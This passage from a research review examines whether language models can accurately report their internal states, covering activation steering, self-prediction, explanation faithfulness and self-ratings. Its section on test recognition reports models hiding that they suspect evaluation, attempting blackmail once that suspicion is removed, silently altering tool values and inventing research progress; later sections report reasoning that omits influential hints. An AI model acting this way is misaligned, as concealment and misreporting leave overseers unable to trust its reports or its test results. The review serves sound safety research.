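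An effect on a model's choices is not enough to show that the model has access to the state causing it. Alcohol changes a driver's decisions even when she doesn't know how much is in her blood. Similarly, the pain direction might weaken a model's avoidance of harm without giving the model information it could use in reasoning. The direction would then influence the model's behavior, but the model would not be withholding something it knows.

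There is also disagreement about what the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues report that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. The publisher of a modified Qwen model argues that it only marks pain as a topic, regardless of who is in pain. If that is right, a model has no reason to report that it is in pain itself.

Ferrara's tests do not fully support either view. First-person sentences about pain registered on the direction about twice as strongly as third-person versions of the same sentences, which a pure topic signal would not explain. Ferrara also presented each of 20 insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, at a coworker or at the user. Those aimed at the assistant registered more strongly than the other two kinds in 15 of Qwen 32B's 64 layers and in only 3 of Llama's 32. In the late layers of all three models, harm aimed at other people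 registered more strongly than harm aimed at the assistant.

"Pain" may also be the wrong word for the state. With the direction active, Llama completed neutral prompts with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never with words for physical pain, so a model could reasonably reject the label. But a wrong label cannot explain why the models without adapters nearly always said that nothing had changed, or why letting them describe their state in their own words did not help.

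The failure to report was partly specific to pain and sadness. When Ferrara injected joy, calm or the topic of the ocean into the smaller Qwen model, the probability of the matching answer often rose more than the probabilities of the other answers, beyond what the text could explain. Injecting pain or sadness never had this effect. The rise was usually too small to change the answer, but it suggests that some information about internal states reaches the report.

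The trained reporter's success doesn't show that the model had access to the state before training. The adapter changes how attention heads move information through the network, so training may have built a new route from the state to the model's reports, much as if someone had connected a probe to the model's output.

Ferrara tested this by training an adapter on six states and then injecting five others. Llama named none of the new states, and Qwen named each of them in at most 6% of trials. Qwen called sadness "pain", the most similar state in its training, every time. If the training had unlocked a general ability to report internal states, the models should have done better. The test is inconclusive because the training never rewarded the new states' labels, so the models may have learned not to use them.

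Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that improved a model's reports even of concepts that were not used in the training, which is better evidence that the ability existed beforehand. But they used a different model and asked about ordinary concepts, so their result does not show that models also have an unused ability to report the pain state.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

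Researchers planted all of these states, but models also form judgements of their own that they may not mention, such as that they are being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Sometimes the model writes this suspicion in its reasoning, where a person or program can read it, but in other cases the only signs are in its activations.

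Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model had access to company emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, its J-space contained "leverage" and "threat" but also "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, and it never attempted blackmail.

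Most of this recognition was therefore visible in the text, although the lens showed it earlier. The remaining 29% of runs, in which the model never mentioned a test, are more relevant to unspoken recognition. A model computes the same activations each time it reads the same prompt, so these runs started with the same internal signs as the others. In some of them, the model probably recognized the test without writing it down, though the signs may also have faded as the run went on.

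The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Written recognition of the test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The researchers also removed the vectors for "experiment" and "hypothetical", which may have weakened more than the idea of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern, with covert harmful behaviour increasing when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreasing when they added it.

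A clearer case comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing program told the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results in its reply and described made-up research progress instead. As the model read the search results, its J-space was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". It had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model, but it did not tell the user. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, "honest" and "disclosure" appeared in its J-space.

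In an audit of Opus 4.6, a tool gave the model a wrong value. The model replaced it with the right one without saying so, and "secret" appeared in its J-space just after the wrong value. In both audits, the words in the J-space fit what the model did, but the lens readings alone cannot show that the recognition caused the behavior.

Pre-release tests suggest that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites results that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed to the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

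The gap between 80% and 2.3% does not directly measure concealment. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have classified the conversation as a test beforehand, and a model that had may not mention it because nothing in the task called for it. The 80% also covers only conversations that were tests. A model that classified every conversation as a test would score 100%, so researchers also need to know how often it makes that mistake with real users. The trend is more informative. Disclosure fell while recognition rose, which rules out the reassuring explanation that the model disclosed less because it was recognising fewer tests.

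This makes it less safe for developers to rely on what a model writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

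## Comparing what language models say about themselves with what they do

A developer can also check a model's statements about itself against its behaviour. If a model says it would choose the cheaper of two flats, the developer can give it that choice and see which it picks. Much of this work doesn't require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can do it on models whose weights are secret. They often test for privileged access by comparing the model's answers with those of an observer that has the same evidence.

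### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the second character of the answer they would give if asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they asked the same model for the next country. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the question. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

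Before any special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on tasks left out of the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether the trained models used information that an outsider lacked, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. Greater ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about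 Llama levelled off at about 35%. In the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

The trained models also learned to predict how likely their different answers were, though their training examples gave only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On an animal task, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training for prediction across models cut it only to 21.3.

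In another test, the researchers trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So its predictions partly followed the change, as grounded reports should, although most were still wrong.

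Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first produce "Fuji" internally and then report the "u". This would help explain why the method failed on harder tasks. The trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating a long text before writing any of it. They also could not tell whether their answers leaned towards a user's opinion, and the training did not consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks.

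Self-simulation would give a model privileged access, because the model can run its own computation, while an outsider would have to imitate it. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would not require a second-order process. The model could compute what it would say without representing anything about that computation.

### Outsiders that resemble the model

A model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can simply because the other model is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which training began.

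They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure uses the probability that the model gives to each sentence:

preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

The researchers measured a model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The first was the natural log of the ratio of the sentences' probabilities. If a model makes "The keys are here" eight times as likely as "The keys is here", its preference is log 8, or about 2.1. For the second, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

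On 294 pairs of sentences that had produced some disagreement between models, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a closely related model. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers were no more closely tied to its own probabilities than to another model's. They found the same when models chose the next word in a passage, including in nonsense passages with no right answer.

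However, these questions were about English, not the model. A model that has learned the rules of grammar can say which sentence is better without relying on what it would be likely to write, just as a person can correct a mistake she often makes herself. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of linguistic knowledge are partly separate, but weaker evidence about how well a model could describe its own behaviour if asked.

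The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly before such training. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of that study, a co-author of the study says it is easy to find tasks on which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. But the objection about resemblance still applies to the positive result. None of the other models used to predict Llama was a near-copy of it. A near-copy might have predicted Llama just as well by simulating itself, in which case Llama's success would not require information that only Llama has.

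### How large the advantage is

Later studies have found a small advantage or none. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. If *a*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is

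(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that it delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% has a value of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations had values between 11% and 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The explanations' value fell in all five families tested, by between 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). Some of the models could have used their private written reasoning to explain their answers, but the Gemma models don't produce any, so this cannot fully explain the drop. The replacement explanations still had 88–95% of the value of the models' own. Some of the gap could also exist because models from other families are less similar to the models whose answers they explained.

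*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with questions about odd behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

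*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would behave in particular ways. When a model read a record of its own past behaviour, its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.19 on average. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour from the same record, the average correlation was 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model describing itself, although one pair of models did show one on a single task.

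Self-simulation could explain much of this pattern. A model can produce a short answer internally, but it would have to compare two runs to predict the effect of an edit, and average over many runs to predict how often it does something. An outsider with general knowledge of models may make those predictions equally well. This remains a conjecture, and one result fits it poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, showing models the exact questions they would face raised the correlation only to 0.24. Models may need training before they can benefit from self-simulation.

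### Internal states that the words give away

Singh and colleagues also compared models with word-only classifiers on a task from Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements that contradicted what the models had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held the true answer and the false one, and sorted each measurement into one of three classes. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the class for new cases.

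Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Its input included neither the false statement nor any sign of a conflict.

| Model and answer | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
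| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier could probably use how common the names are, since models are less likely to abandon facts that appeared often in their training data. It also had up to 450 examples to learn from, so the table doesn't show that it learned faster than the models. But the words contain enough information to reach the models' scores, so those scores aren't evidence that the models used information about their own activations, though they might have.

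This objection applies only where the labels follow from the text. It does not explain why Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, because GPT-4o was given the same text.

### Describing a habit learned in training

Researchers can also train a model to have a new habit and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. A model trained to write insecure code then said, "The code I write is insecure."

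Song and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write insecure code may be able to describe this habit without examining it, which would be a form of causal bypassing. Text on the internet already links insecure code with descriptions of insecure code, so training on the code could make the descriptions more likely.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation less likely in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by training models to make choices using random weights, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy. They could not have inferred them from common sense, because no text links a particular character with a weight of −37 for ceiling height. Further training on accurate reports improved the models' descriptions, even for choices that this training had not covered. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the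 models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in this way, accurate descriptions emerged late. To find out what had changed inside the model, they removed the added weights one layer after another and checked when its choices and reports deteriorated. Both deteriorated five or six layers earlier in the version that described itself accurately than in the inaccurate one. The preferences had apparently moved to layers where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them.

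They then tested this idea on the 14-billion-weight model. When they trained all 40 of its layers, the model learned to choose well but could not describe its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate, although none of this training included descriptions of preferences. This is some of the best evidence that training can create access as well as a matching description, because the researchers changed only where the model could store the information. The result also fits the idea that a system may fail to report information because it does not reach the parts of the system that produce reports.

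In the same experiments, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices, but their stated weights were negatively correlated with the weights they used. A user who believed the stated weights would have been worse off than one who ignored them. Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain the negative correlation.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues directly trained models to describe what their internal features encode, what would happen if someone altered their activations, and which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Atkinson and colleagues note that the model explaining itself also needed much less data. A model's activations are already in a format that its later layers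 can read, while another model would first have to learn to translate them. The advantage may therefore not require any special faculty of self-observation.

Training on correct descriptions can also teach a model to rely on a shortcut. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which models reported an internal signal accurately but drew on other information that usually accompanied it. The models relied less on that information after training on cases in which researchers had altered the signal.

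After the GPT-4o model was trained on Claude's answers, its predictions about its own behaviour partly followed its new habits. This is evidence that it was not just repeating a memorised description of itself. But the habits were simple, such as how to continue a list of animals. A developer would need the same result for habits that matter, such as flattering users.

### Explaining a sum

Models can also misdescribe what they have just done. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They used a simplified copy of the model's computation, made of features they could label, and checked the important features by intervening on the original model.

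The model worked along two paths at once:

- An approximate path combined the rough sizes of the two numbers and concluded that the sum was somewhere near 92.
- An exact path looked only at the last digits. From 6 and 9 it concluded that the sum ended in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together gave the correct answer without either path carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the model had not used it. The model learned to explain addition from texts written by people and to do it by being trained to predict the right digits, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method.

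*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes models' wrong descriptions of how they did a calculation among its examples of inaccurate self-reports. These descriptions closely resemble the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected, because an observer who knew nothing about the model's internals would have guessed the same method. The example applies when the model answers without writing out its steps. If it had worked through the method taught in school in writing before answering, those steps would have been part of the process that produced the answer.

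### Hints that models do not mention

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text includes what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a full account of the model's reasoning would mention the hint.

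Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The models may still have been able to report the hint's influence, since nobody had asked them about it. Asking them directly is a better test of whether they can. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-397B was asked to explain its answers and was right about whether a hint was responsible 59% of the time. This was no better than a capable outside reader, as Claude Opus 4.8 was right 64% of the time when it read the same conversations. Training Qwen on explanations of its own behaviour raised its accuracy to 68%.

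Newer models are harder to test in this way because hints change their answers less often. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests lose their value as models improve. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model whose answers are rarely changed by planted hints may still not disclose other influences. Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which reasoning models' written reasoning did not reveal what had driven their behaviour in ordinary conversations. They also cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

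Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion, a measure that does not depend on hints. By this measure, 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model were highly misleading, compared with 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and 6.4% from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures include explanations for answers that no hint had influenced, so they do not show that newer models are more open than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

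In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Had it followed its stated principle, it would have continued both times. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

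### Rating an internal state with a number

Some researchers ask models to rate their internal states, for example how happy they are on a scale from 0 to 9. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They use these names for patterns in the models' activations and take no position on whether models feel anything.

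They generated 100 conversations of ten turns with each of eight open models, which had between 1 and 27 billion weights. After every turn they asked for a rating, then removed the question so that it could not affect the rest of the conversation. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. If a model gave 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 20%, its rating was

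0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7.

The ratings and the probe scores often moved in opposite directions. Over a conversation, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe scores fell. A faulty probe could cause this, so the researchers tested the probes by adding each one's direction to the models' activations. Another model compared the resulting replies and could identify which ones expressed more of the state the probe was meant to measure.

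The timing of the measurement made a large difference. Among the models and states where the probe's readings and the ratings were clearly related, readings taken before the question accounted for 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Readings taken just as the model began to answer accounted for 13.6%.

Asking the question itself shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. The shift had little to do with feelings, because a question about the length of the model's last response moved the reading by the same amount. Both questions asked for a single number, so part of the shift may come from preparing to write a digit instead of a paragraph. Either way, the rating follows a state that largely did not exist until someone asked. The model could in principle have used its earlier activations, but Martorell and Bianchi found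 no strong evidence that it did.

Strengthening or weakening a state changed its rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the states have some causal effect on the ratings. But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant", which is another name for the model.

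Larger models' ratings were no better at reflecting the model's state before the question, although the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Anthropic has compared numeric ratings with probe readings in its own much larger models and found at most a moderate correlation. It took the probe readings only after asking the question, so the correlation may overstate how well the ratings describe the model's state beforehand.
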